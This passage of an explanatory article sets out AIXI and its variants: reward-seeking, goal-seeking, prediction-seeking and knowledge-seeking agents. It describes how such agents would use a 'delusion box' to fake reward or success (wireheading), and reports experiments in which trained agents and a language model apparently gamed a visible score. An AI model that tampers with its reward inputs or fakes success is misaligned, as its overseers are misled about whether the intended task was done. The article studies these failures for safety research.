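# Knowledge-seeking and survival agents as alternatives to reward-maximizing AIXI

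## Background: universal agents, rewards and utility functions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Knowledge-seeking agents and survival agents are variants that learn and plan as AIXI does, but a knowledge-seeking agent values what it learns about its environment, and a survival agent values keeping its own code intact.

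Researchers are interested in such variants because a capable agent may find it easier to take control of its reward signal than to do the intended task. Theorists call this reward hijacking or wireheading. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compared several kinds of agent that can rewrite their own inputs, and argued that only the knowledge-seeking one still behaves as intended. The exact definitions, which start from AIXI, determine whether this claim is right and whether such an agent escapes reward hijacking only by acquiring other dangerous drives, such as gathering resources or running destructive experiments.

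### Actions, percepts and histories

The model is a loop in which, at each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation and, for an agent that seeks reward, a numerical reward. In an example from Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chess player gets a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The full record of actions and percepts so far is called the history, and it is the only information the agent has when choosing its next action.

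A small maze from Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) shows why the whole history matters. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it observes four bits that indicate whether there is a wall on each side. It loses 1 point for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, while on a "dispenser" tile it receives 100 points with some fixed probability. Many tiles look alike, and a dispenser looks exactly like an empty tile, so the latest percept is rarely enough to determine where the agent is, though its past moves and rewards might be.

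In this theory, an environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. A program is consistent with a history if, given the history's actions, it outputs exactly the history's percepts. A universal agent plans over all computable environments consistent with its history. This class is far wider than ordinary reinforcement learning allows for, since textbook methods usually assume that the agent sees the complete current state and can recover from any mistake. A universal agent cannot rely on either assumption. Its environment may contain traps, which are situations that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer achieve what it values.

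### The prior and the mixture

Before it observes anything, AIXI gives each program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits a degree of belief, or weight, of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024, and a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) reads its input from fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program halves with every extra bit. Every computable environment therefore starts with some weight, and simpler ones start with more.

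The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant. That constant may not be harmless, as discussed below.

The agent predicts by averaging. Write $\nu$ for a candidate environment, $w_\nu$ for the agent's current belief in it and $\nu(e)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the next percept $e$, given the history and the chosen action. The agent's overall prediction, called the mixture, is

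$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e).$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept more probability than the average $\xi(e)$, and loses weight if it gave less. If a deterministic program predicted a different percept, its weight drops to zero permanently. Random environments need no separate treatment because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

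Suppose an agent has a button and a light, and considers only two hypotheses. Under "reliable" the light comes on at every press, and under "random" it comes on half the time. Let the description of "reliable" be one bit shorter, so that it starts with twice the weight, 2/3 against 1/3. The mixture then gives a probability of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 that the light comes on at the first press. If it does, the weight of "reliable" rises to (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 4/5 and that of "random" falls to 1/5. If the light comes on again at the second press, the weights become 8/9 and 1/9. If the light ever stays off after a press, the weight of "reliable" drops to zero.

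For pure prediction, the mixture works extremely well even with infinitely many hypotheses. If the true environment is computable, the mixture's expected squared error, summed over an unlimited future, stays below roughly 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for that environment, plus a constant. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero. Hutter proves a similar convergence result for an agent that acts, but only for the actions the agent actually takes. Its predictions about actions it never tries can stay wrong forever, which is part of why AIXI can fail to explore enough.

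### AIXI's action rule

Given these beliefs, AIXI picks the action that leads to the most expected reward, on the assumption that it will also choose well later on. Hutter writes the rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is the universal machine, and the last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into this sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. The alternating signs in front of it represent the planning. Each $\Sigma$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action once that percept is known. The "arg max" at the far left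 returns the action itself instead of its value.

The button example shows how the alternation matters. Suppose a press gives a reward of 1 if the light comes on and 0 if it stays dark, and add a second button that always gives 0.85. With one step left, AIXI chooses the second button, because the first has an expected reward of only 5/6, or about 0.83. With two steps left, it tries the first button. If the light comes on, pressing that button again has an expected reward of 0.9. If the light stays dark, AIXI can switch to the second button. The expected total is 0.833 + (5/6 × 0.9) + (1/6 × 0.85) = 1.725, against 1.70 for pressing the second button twice. AIXI needs no bonus for curiosity to experiment. It does so because the information increases its expected reward, and it will stop when the information no longer does.

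No computer can run this rule, because it sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and there is no general way to tell which. A computation can approach AIXI's choice in the limit, but there may be no way to confirm that it has reached it. Simplified versions can run, and Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

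Theorists study the full model anyway because it marks an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls it "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence". Hutter and Orseau are among the report's authors, so this is the field's view of itself. The report acknowledges that AIXI theory does not drive most modern AI development, and compares it to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell anyone how to build an engine. The idealization is especially useful for studying goals, because if an agent that cannot miscalculate still does something its designers did not want, lack of skill is not the explanation, and the likely cause is what it was built to value.

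AIXI is optimal only on average. It earns the highest expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by its prior, but other agents can beat it in any particular one. A bad choice of prior can also severely hurt its performance. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) recounts a theorem by Jan Leike and Hutter that for any computable way of behaving, there is a universal prior under which the agent sticks to that behaviour as long as it expects more than some small, fixed amount of value from it. Such an agent still gives every hypothesis some weight, but never does the experiment that would change its mind.

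### Utility agents and horizons

To get from AIXI to its relatives, one replaces the reward with a fixed function of the history. The result is a utility agent. Ring and Orseau specify one completely by five things: a utility function $u$, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1; a horizon function $w$, which says how much utility at each future step counts; a prior $\rho$; a set of possible actions; and a set of possible observations. At time $t$, the value of a history $h$ and the value of taking action $a$ after it are

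$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha),\qquad v_t(ha)=\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao).$$

Here $|h|$ is the length of the history, and $o$ is the next observation, which in this notation includes any reward. The left equation adds the weighted utility at this step to the value of the best next action. The right equation averages over what the agent might then observe. Together they alternate max and $\Sigma$ as AIXI does, and they reduce to AIXI when $u(h)$ is the latest reward and the prior is the one from the previous sections.

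The agents that Ring and Orseau compare "differ only by their utility and horizon functions". Aslanides and colleagues ran knowledge-seeking agents and a reward-seeking agent in a common software framework, and needed to change only the utility function. So when one of these agents takes a shortcut that another ignores, the cause is its utility function or how far ahead it plans.

An agent's behavior also depends on how much weight it gives to each future step. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent weights all steps equally up to a fixed distance and ignores the rest. Their goal-seeking agent halves the weight with each further step, so it tries to reach its goal quickly. Their knowledge-seeking agent counts only a single moment, a fixed distance in the future, and is indifferent to how much it knows before then. Another common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant at each step.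 With a constant of 0.9, 95 percent of the total weight lies within the next 29 steps; with 0.99, it lies within the next 299. Aslanides calls such a distance the effective horizon.

Hutter gives an example of what can go wrong when an agent looks infinitely far ahead. Suppose that $s$ days of unrewarded work earn $s^2$ days of rewarded holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. One that lives longer should work longer first. An agent with no final day can always do better by postponing the holiday, so it works forever and never receives any reward.

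Some programs in the mixture produce percepts for a while and then stop. No algorithm can filter them all out, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which one action safely yields a reward of 1, while another yields 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. If reward weights start at 1/2 and halve at each step, always taking the safe action has value 1 and always taking the risky one has value 2/3. Death here means no further reward, so it is bad when rewards are positive and attractive when they are negative.

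A general utility function must also assign a value to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability represents a real chance of dying, and they think it just as natural to treat it as ignorance. Orseau had earlier suggested a broad class of utility functions without working out the mathematics, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for a wide range of them.

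### Measuring uncertainty in bits

An agent that values knowledge needs a way to measure it, and two quantities from information theory do most of the work. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

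The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and someone predicts it as though it were fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. If the coin is fair and the prediction is 90 percent heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Because the order of the two distributions matters, mathematicians do not call the divergence a distance. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

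Both quantities apply to beliefs as well as to coins. In the button example, the agent's starting weights of 2/3 and 1/3 have an entropy of 0.92 bits. A lit press lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, and a dark one lowers it to zero. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 0.06 bits after a lit press and 1.58 bits after a dark one, so the agent would learn far more from the unlikely dark press.

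### An agent outside its world

Everything so far treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines. In Hutter's original description, each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, and they exchange only actions and percepts. The environment therefore cannot read or damage the agent's calculations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. A real machine has parts that its environment can break. Ring and Orseau call the assumption of separate machines unrealistic and drop it when they consider survival.

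A second, more technical difficulty is that AIXI considers only computable environments (strictly, a slightly larger class that a computer can approximate from below), and AIXI itself falls outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI may therefore be outside the class that the first AIXI considers.

Researchers have tried several repairs. One gives the agent and its environments access to the same specially constructed oracle, so that the agent fits inside its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. Later work by Orseau and Ring goes further and makes the agent only some bits on the environment's tape, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is still a useful theory of intelligence. They themselves examine the most obvious repair, having the agent predict its actions and percepts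 together as one sequence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even an environment that just echoes each action back. However, those sequences are chosen to be as hard as possible for the agent, which may never produce one itself.

Reward hijacking is possible even in the dualist picture, where the agent and environment are separate machines. The separation protects the agent's code, but the agent's actions can still affect whatever in the environment produces its percepts, which include the reward.

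## The delusion box and the agents that use it

Ring and Orseau represent an agent's control over its own percepts with a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which they define broadly as any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its inputs. In practice it might be a flaw in a sensor, or access to the hardware that delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

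*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small working example of a delusion box. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent that enters it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered. The plants keep drying out, but an agent that stays there receives the maximum reward.

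### How the box works

The agent's whole environment consists of two parts: an inner environment, which contains the world and the task, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment outputs an observation $o^e_t$, reward included. The box converts it into $o_t$, and the agent receives only $o_t$. The agent's action also has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The second part, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The first part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on the observation:

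$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. Suppose the inner environment outputs "wall ahead" with a reward of 0.2. An agent that sends the program "replace the reward with 1" receives "wall ahead" with a reward of 1. A different program could replace the whole percept, including the observation "wall ahead". Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program.

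The agent must learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau consider only what the agent does after this stage. They assume that it has already explored and is as confident that the box exists as their arguments require. This is a substantial assumption, because universal agents can stop exploring before they find the box, and would then never use it.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and offer theorems and proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the arguments and judges that they look formal but are not complete proofs. He also observes that they apply to an agent with any prior, not just AIXI's, which favors simple environments.

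### The reward-seeking agent

AIXI is a special case of the reward-seeking agent, whose utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent counts every step within its horizon equally. Statement 1 is that this agent will use the box, programming it to output a reward of 1 at every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to an entry in the LessWrong wiki.

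How confident must the agent be? Let $P$ be its belief that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects per step if there is a box but it does not use it. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per step. If the box does not exist, it gets at least 0. Trying is therefore worth at least $P$ per step. If the agent makes no attempt, it gets $\bar r$ when there is a box and at most 1 when there is none, so this option is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent must prefer the box once

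$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns no reward without the box will use it once it believes the box is more than 0.5 likely to work. The threshold rises to 0.67 if the agent earns 0.5 per step without the box, and to 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that is doing better at its task has less to gain from the box, so it must be more confident that the box will work before using it.

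The agent will switch at these thresholds at the latest, because the derivation assumes that in a world without a box, trying to use one earns nothing, while not trying earns the maximum. A real attempt might lose much less reward. If a failed attempt loses none, any belief above zero that the box exists is enough, provided that the agent is not already getting the maximum reward.

The cap on reward also affects whether an agent wireheads. Aslanides built a maze with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the software can handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. With a reward that large, even a tiny chance that the tile works can outweigh anything the agent could earn without it. He intended the demonstration as an illustration, and remarks that wireheading is, almost by definition, the rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward.

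Once the box outputs a constant 1, the ordinary part of the agent's action no longer affects its reward. The agent might still do the intended task, but only by accident. More careful reasoning would not stop an agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, would use it too. This is because the machine judges what is worthwhile by the same utility function.

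Experiments with trained systems offer less direct evidence. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms on the tomato garden and other small worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but in the worlds where that reward differed from the designers' goal, they did poorly on a hidden measure of that goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the garden to language models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score but only 3.4 on the hidden one, a gap consistent with use of the bucket. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The instructions described neither the goal nor the rewards, so GPT-5-mini may have stood under the bucket without trying to gain reward.

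A trained system can also abandon its task when an ideal planner would not. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a puzzle in which they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial "needs", which in most runs grew over time, and they earned extra reward for reducing them. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs at once, the agents learned to solve the puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The extra reward could never exceed 0.75 per attempt, and in each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one way of solving the puzzle earned more than that. The best plan was to reset the needs once or twice and then solve the puzzle, but the trained agents ended up acting almost at random.

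Ring and Orseau's agent abandons its task because the delusion box gives more reward. Metoyer's agents also abandoned their task, even though solving the puzzle gave more reward. Increasing the reward for the puzzle would not necessarily have helped, but in one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough to get every agent to solve it again.

### The goal-seeking agent

Replacing the reward signal with a built-in goal does not solve the problem. The goal-seeking agent's utility is 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. But the function that checks for success takes only the agent's observations as input. A chess-playing agent of this kind might have the goal of seeing a screen that announces its victory, and a fake screen would count as much as a real one.

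Hibbard (2013) considers the box a natural extension of wireheading to such agents in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The word comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent a current through the wires. Hibbard (2014) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that rats in later experiments preferred stimulating their reward centers to eating, even when this meant starving. For a reward-seeking agent, the box closely resembles the lever. A goal-seeking agent has no reward center to stimulate, but it can still use the box to make itself see success.

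Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box as well. For this agent, success loses half its weight with each further step. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that would count as success, and let $l$ be the number of steps that the agent needs to produce success in the inner environment. The real route cannot be shorter than the fake one, because success requires at least $n$ observations either way. Faking success is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-n}$, and the real route is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent must therefore choose the box once

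$$P>2^{\,n-l}.$$

Suppose the agent can fake success in 3 steps, while real success takes 10. Fake success then has a weight of 1/8 and real success 1/1024, so the agent will choose the box once its belief exceeds $2^{-7}$ (1/128, or less than 1 percent). If both routes took 10 steps, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would give the agent no reason to cheat.

The threshold is so low mainly because the agent is so impatient. If the weight fell by only 1 percent per step, the threshold would be $0.99^7$, or about 0.93, again assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing. If the agent could instead return to the real route after three wasted steps, it would choose the box at a belief of about 0.29. A more patient agent needs more confidence to choose the box, but as long as the fake route is shorter, a sufficiently confident agent will take it.

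After faking success, the agent has no more utility to gain. All its actions are then equally good, so it takes the first one in alphabetical order under Ring and Orseau's tie-breaking rule.

### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It predicts the observation with the highest probability under its mixture, and it has the same horizon as the reward-seeking agent. According to Statement 3, it will use the box to make its inputs easier to predict instead of studying its environment closely, even though understanding the environment would also make it easier to predict.

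The argument relies on a limit to how many mistakes a good predictor makes. If the agent predicts wrongly, the actual observation had a probability of at most 1/2, because otherwise the agent would have predicted it. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the total weight of the environments still consistent with the history. Since the true environment $q$ never loses its starting weight $\rho(q)$, the number of mistakes cannot be much more than $-\log_2\rho(q)$. If that weight is $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes at most about 1,000 mistakes.

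The environments that contain a delusion box have more starting weight together than any one of them has alone. If their combined weight is $2^{-20}$, the agent may need about 20 mistakes to learn that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn exactly how the world behind it works. Ring and Orseau argue that once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will program the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros, and all its predictions will be correct from then on.

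This is the loosest of the three arguments because, unlike the others, it does not compare the expected values of the two options. The box's advantage may also be limited. In a deterministic world, an agent that kept watching would eventually stop making mistakes, so in the example the box prevents fewer than 1,000. Still, an agent that cares only about correct predictions will accept any reduction in mistakes that has no downside. In a world with real randomness, the mistakes never stop, so the number the box prevents grows with how far ahead the agent looks.

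A reward-seeking agent can use the delusion box to overwrite only its reward and leave the rest of the percept unchanged, so it can still see the wall ahead while receiving a reward of 1. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its entire input, because its utility depends on all of it and the agent might fail to predict whatever the box lets through unchanged. As a result, it can no longer observe its real surroundings. The goal-seeking agent generally has the same problem, since the observations that count as success must replace real ones.

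Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behavior to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. They think the two blinded agents resemble human users more closely. A reward-seeking agent gains no utility from watching the world if nothing can harm it, but it does if the environment can alter its code.

### Inputs and the world

Ring and Orseau argue that none of these agents is inherently interested in its environment. Each cares only about "some inner value", which may be a reward, a particular series of observations, or a match between prediction and input. The utility functions still work as written, so *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats the delusion box as tampering with the input to a reward function, which it distinguishes from tampering with the function itself. Protecting the function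 from changes would not stop the agent from feeding it false information.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) draws a similar distinction between optimizing evidence and optimizing the state of the world. A chess agent that optimizes evidence will make its sensors show a win if it can, while one that values winning positions on the board will try to win the game. The paper compares these agents using the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, but an agent that values the state of the world would not. However, somebody has to define which states the second agent should value, and this is hard when the goal is as vague as making people happy.

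Leike and colleagues ask how an agent in the tomato garden could tell that the bucket only changes what it sees. A device that turned on a sprinkler and watered every plant at once would look the same to the agent. If the agent's utility depends only on how the garden looks, it has no reason to find out which one it has discovered. Leike and colleagues see some promise in letting agents learn about the reward of a situation from sources outside that situation, because an agent with several sources can notice when one of them is corrupt.

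Ring and Orseau exempt the knowledge-seeking agent from their diagnosis. They describe it as interested in every part of its environment, and argue that it will not use the box consistently. But its utility function also depends only on the history, so if it does resist the box, the reason must be what that function measures.

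## Making knowledge the goal: three definitions and what each agent does

A knowledge-seeking agent's utility function measures what the agent learns. Researchers have defined such agents in three main ways. The Square and Shannon agents value percepts they thought improbable. The KL agent, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, values percepts that help it work out which environment it is in. The three behave similarly in a deterministic world, but randomness can permanently distract the Square and Shannon agents.

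### Why value knowledge?

A reward-seeking agent depends on whoever supplies the rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau argued that AIXI is therefore not fully autonomous, and proposed an agent that needs no teacher. This agent's goal is "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way". Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff's method of prediction, which learns without acting, and AIXI, which acts to gain reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a version of this general idea in 1991, with a "curious" learner that gains utility by getting better at compressing its observations.

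Giving up reward also removes the trade-off between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones. An agent that values knowledge gains utility by exploring, so it doesn't have to divide its time between the two. Orseau summarized this as "Exploration is exploitation" in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

AIXI does not always handle this conflict well. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior. As Aslanides states the theorem, there is always a computable environment in which, from some step onward, the value of AIXI's behavior stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible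 value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such a gap can arise with just two levers. Suppose the first always gives a reward of 1/2 and the second has given nothing so far. Eventually AIXI considers a reward from the second lever too unlikely to justify another pull, and uses only the first. But some computable environment fits everything AIXI has observed and gives a reward of 1 for every later pull of the second lever. AIXI never finds out whether it is in that environment, because it would receive the same percepts there while pulling only the first lever. Its choice is still correct given its beliefs, because it expects to lose more reward by experimenting again than it would gain.

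In an extreme example, Aslanides gave a reward-seeking agent a prior in which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run. Aslanides and colleagues show a milder case in a larger maze, where the agent explored widely, settled on a poor reward dispenser and missed a better one.

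In the earlier button example, an AIXI that looks only one step ahead always chooses the button with the certain reward, so it never learns whether the other button is reliable. An agent that values information gain would press the uncertain button, because it expects this to reduce its uncertainty by 0.32 bits, while the other button would teach it nothing.

### Valuing improbable percepts

The knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau tested against the delusion box has a very short utility function:

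$$u(h)=-\rho(h).$$

Here $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent's prior assigned to the percepts in the history $h$, given the actions in $h$. The minus sign makes the agent prefer histories that it thought improbable. Adding 1 to the utility would put it between 0 and 1 without changing the agent's choices. As described earlier, the agent counts this utility at only one future moment.

In a deterministic world, preferring improbable histories amounts to learning, because $\rho(h)$ is the total starting weight of the programs still consistent with the history. The agent can lower this total only by ruling out more programs.

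Suppose four equally likely programs remain. One experiment would have the same result under three of them and a different result under the fourth. A second experiment would split the programs two against two, and a third would have a different result under each. If an experiment's possible results have probabilities $p(x)$, the agent's expected utility is proportional to

$$-\sum_x p(x)^2.$$

Researchers call this the Square agent because of this sum. The sum is −0.625 for the first experiment, −0.5 for the second and −0.25 for the third, so the agent chooses the third, which always identifies the program.

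The Shannon agent uses the logarithm of the probability instead:

$$u(h)=-\log_2\xi(h),$$

where $\xi$ is the mixture. This quantity is the agent's surprise in bits: 1 bit for a percept with probability 1/2, and 8 bits for one with probability 1/256. The expected surprise is the entropy of the outcome, so in the example the three experiments are worth 0.81, 1 and 2 bits. The Shannon agent ranks them in the same order as the Square agent does.

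The surprise of a whole history is the sum of the surprises of its percepts, because logarithms turn products into sums. The Square utility is not additive in this way. Aslanides defines a version of the Square agent that values each percept separately. This version may choose differently from Ring and Orseau's original, which values the history as a whole.

The Shannon agent has a stronger preference for rare events than the Square agent. For example, suppose each agent can observe either a fair coin or a device that shows "nothing" three times out of four and otherwise shows one of 256 equally likely symbols. The Square agent prefers the coin (−0.50 versus −0.56). The Shannon agent prefers the device (2.8 bits versus 1) because each symbol is improbable enough to give about 10 bits of surprise. The Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, so a best plan may not exist, whereas the Square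 agent's utility always lies between −1 and 0.

The Square and Shannon agents have the same weakness. A history can be improbable because the agent was uncertain about its environment or because the environment is random, and neither utility function distinguishes the two cases. For example, both agents value seeing three random symbols from a set of 256 as much as an experiment that rules out all but one in 17 million equally likely programs, because each makes the history nearly 17 million times less probable.

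### Valuing information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, addressed this weakness with the KL agent. Its utility depends on its beliefs about environments, not only on how probable it thought its percepts were. Aslanides defines the information gain from a percept $e$ as the resulting drop in the entropy of these beliefs:

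$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot\mid e)).$$

Here $w$ stands for the agent's current beliefs, and $w(\cdot\mid e)$ for its beliefs after it has updated on $e$. When the agent plans, it does not know which percept will arrive, so it averages over all of them using the mixture. Writing out the two entropies gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_e\xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e)-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu.$$

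By Bayes' rule, the updated belief in an environment $\nu$ is $w(\nu\mid e)=w_\nu\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. One can therefore replace $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ in the first term with $w_\nu\,\nu(e)$. The probabilities $\nu(e)$ of all possible percepts add up to 1, so one can also insert $\sum_e\nu(e)$ into the second term without changing it. The two terms then combine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w_\nu}.$$

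Bayes' rule also says that the fraction inside the logarithm equals $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. With this substitution, the inner sum is the divergence of $\nu$ from the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

The expected information gain is thus the average divergence between each environment's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the agent's current belief in each environment. (Aslanides and colleagues print the formula with the updated beliefs as weights, but the derivation gives the current ones.) An action has a high value if the environments the agent considers plausible make different predictions about its result. If they all make the same prediction, the value is zero, however random the result is.

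Splitting the logarithm of $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$ into two parts shows how the KL agent is related to the Shannon agent:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The Shannon agent maximizes the first term. The KL agent subtracts the second term from the first. The second term is the average randomness within the environments themselves, which would remain even if the agent knew which one it was in. If every environment is deterministic, this term is zero, and the two agents make the same choices.

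### Two tests and a random screen

Suppose an agent considers only two environments, A and B, and thinks them equally likely. At each step it can run a clean test, run an unreliable test, or watch a screen. The clean test shows a red light in A and a green light in B. The unreliable test shows the correct color 90 percent of the time. The screen shows one of 256 equally likely symbols in both environments.

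| Action | Entropy of the result | Average randomness within A and B | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90%-reliable test | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Random screen | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |

The Shannon agent chooses the screen and watches it forever. A test would yield at most 1 bit at that step instead of the screen's 8, and knowing the answer would not lead to anything more random than the screen. Watching leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it makes the same choice at every step. The agent is indifferent between the clean test and the unreliable one, because the light is equally likely to be red or green in both. The Square agent makes the same choices.

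The KL agent takes the clean test, and does so immediately if it gives less weight to later steps. If it weighted all steps within its horizon equally, it would have no preference about when to take the test, and if the horizon also moved forward with the agent, it might postpone the test indefinitely. Once the agent knows which environment it is in, it has nothing left to learn, so every action has a value of zero.

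If only the unreliable test were available, the KL agent would repeat it, but the expected gain would fall from 0.53 bits on the first test to 0.21 on the second. If the agent also had an unrelated question with a similar test, it would switch to that question after testing the first one once. Orseau described this tendency in the interview with Muehlhauser, saying he expected the new agent to leave a source of information for a while, explore elsewhere and come back later. The 2011 agent, by contrast, might stare at a detuned television forever, and Orseau acknowledged that one could call this a form of self-delusion.

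An agent that considers all computable environments would not know in advance that the screen was random. It would assign some probability to the symbols following a pattern, so it would expect to learn something by watching. As more symbols arrived without a simple pattern, it would expect to learn less from watching further.

The KL agent's resistance to noise also depends on how it represents its hypotheses. A random environment and the equivalent mixture of deterministic ones give the same predictions but different information gains. Suppose the agent replaces the single hypothesis that the next symbol is random with 256 equally likely hypotheses, each predicting a different symbol. Seeing the symbol now rules out 255 hypotheses and gives the agent 8 bits of information. A KL agent that considered only deterministic programs would therefore watch the screen just as the Shannon agent does,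 because it would have no hypothesis that treats the noise as random.

### Changed beliefs and sharper beliefs

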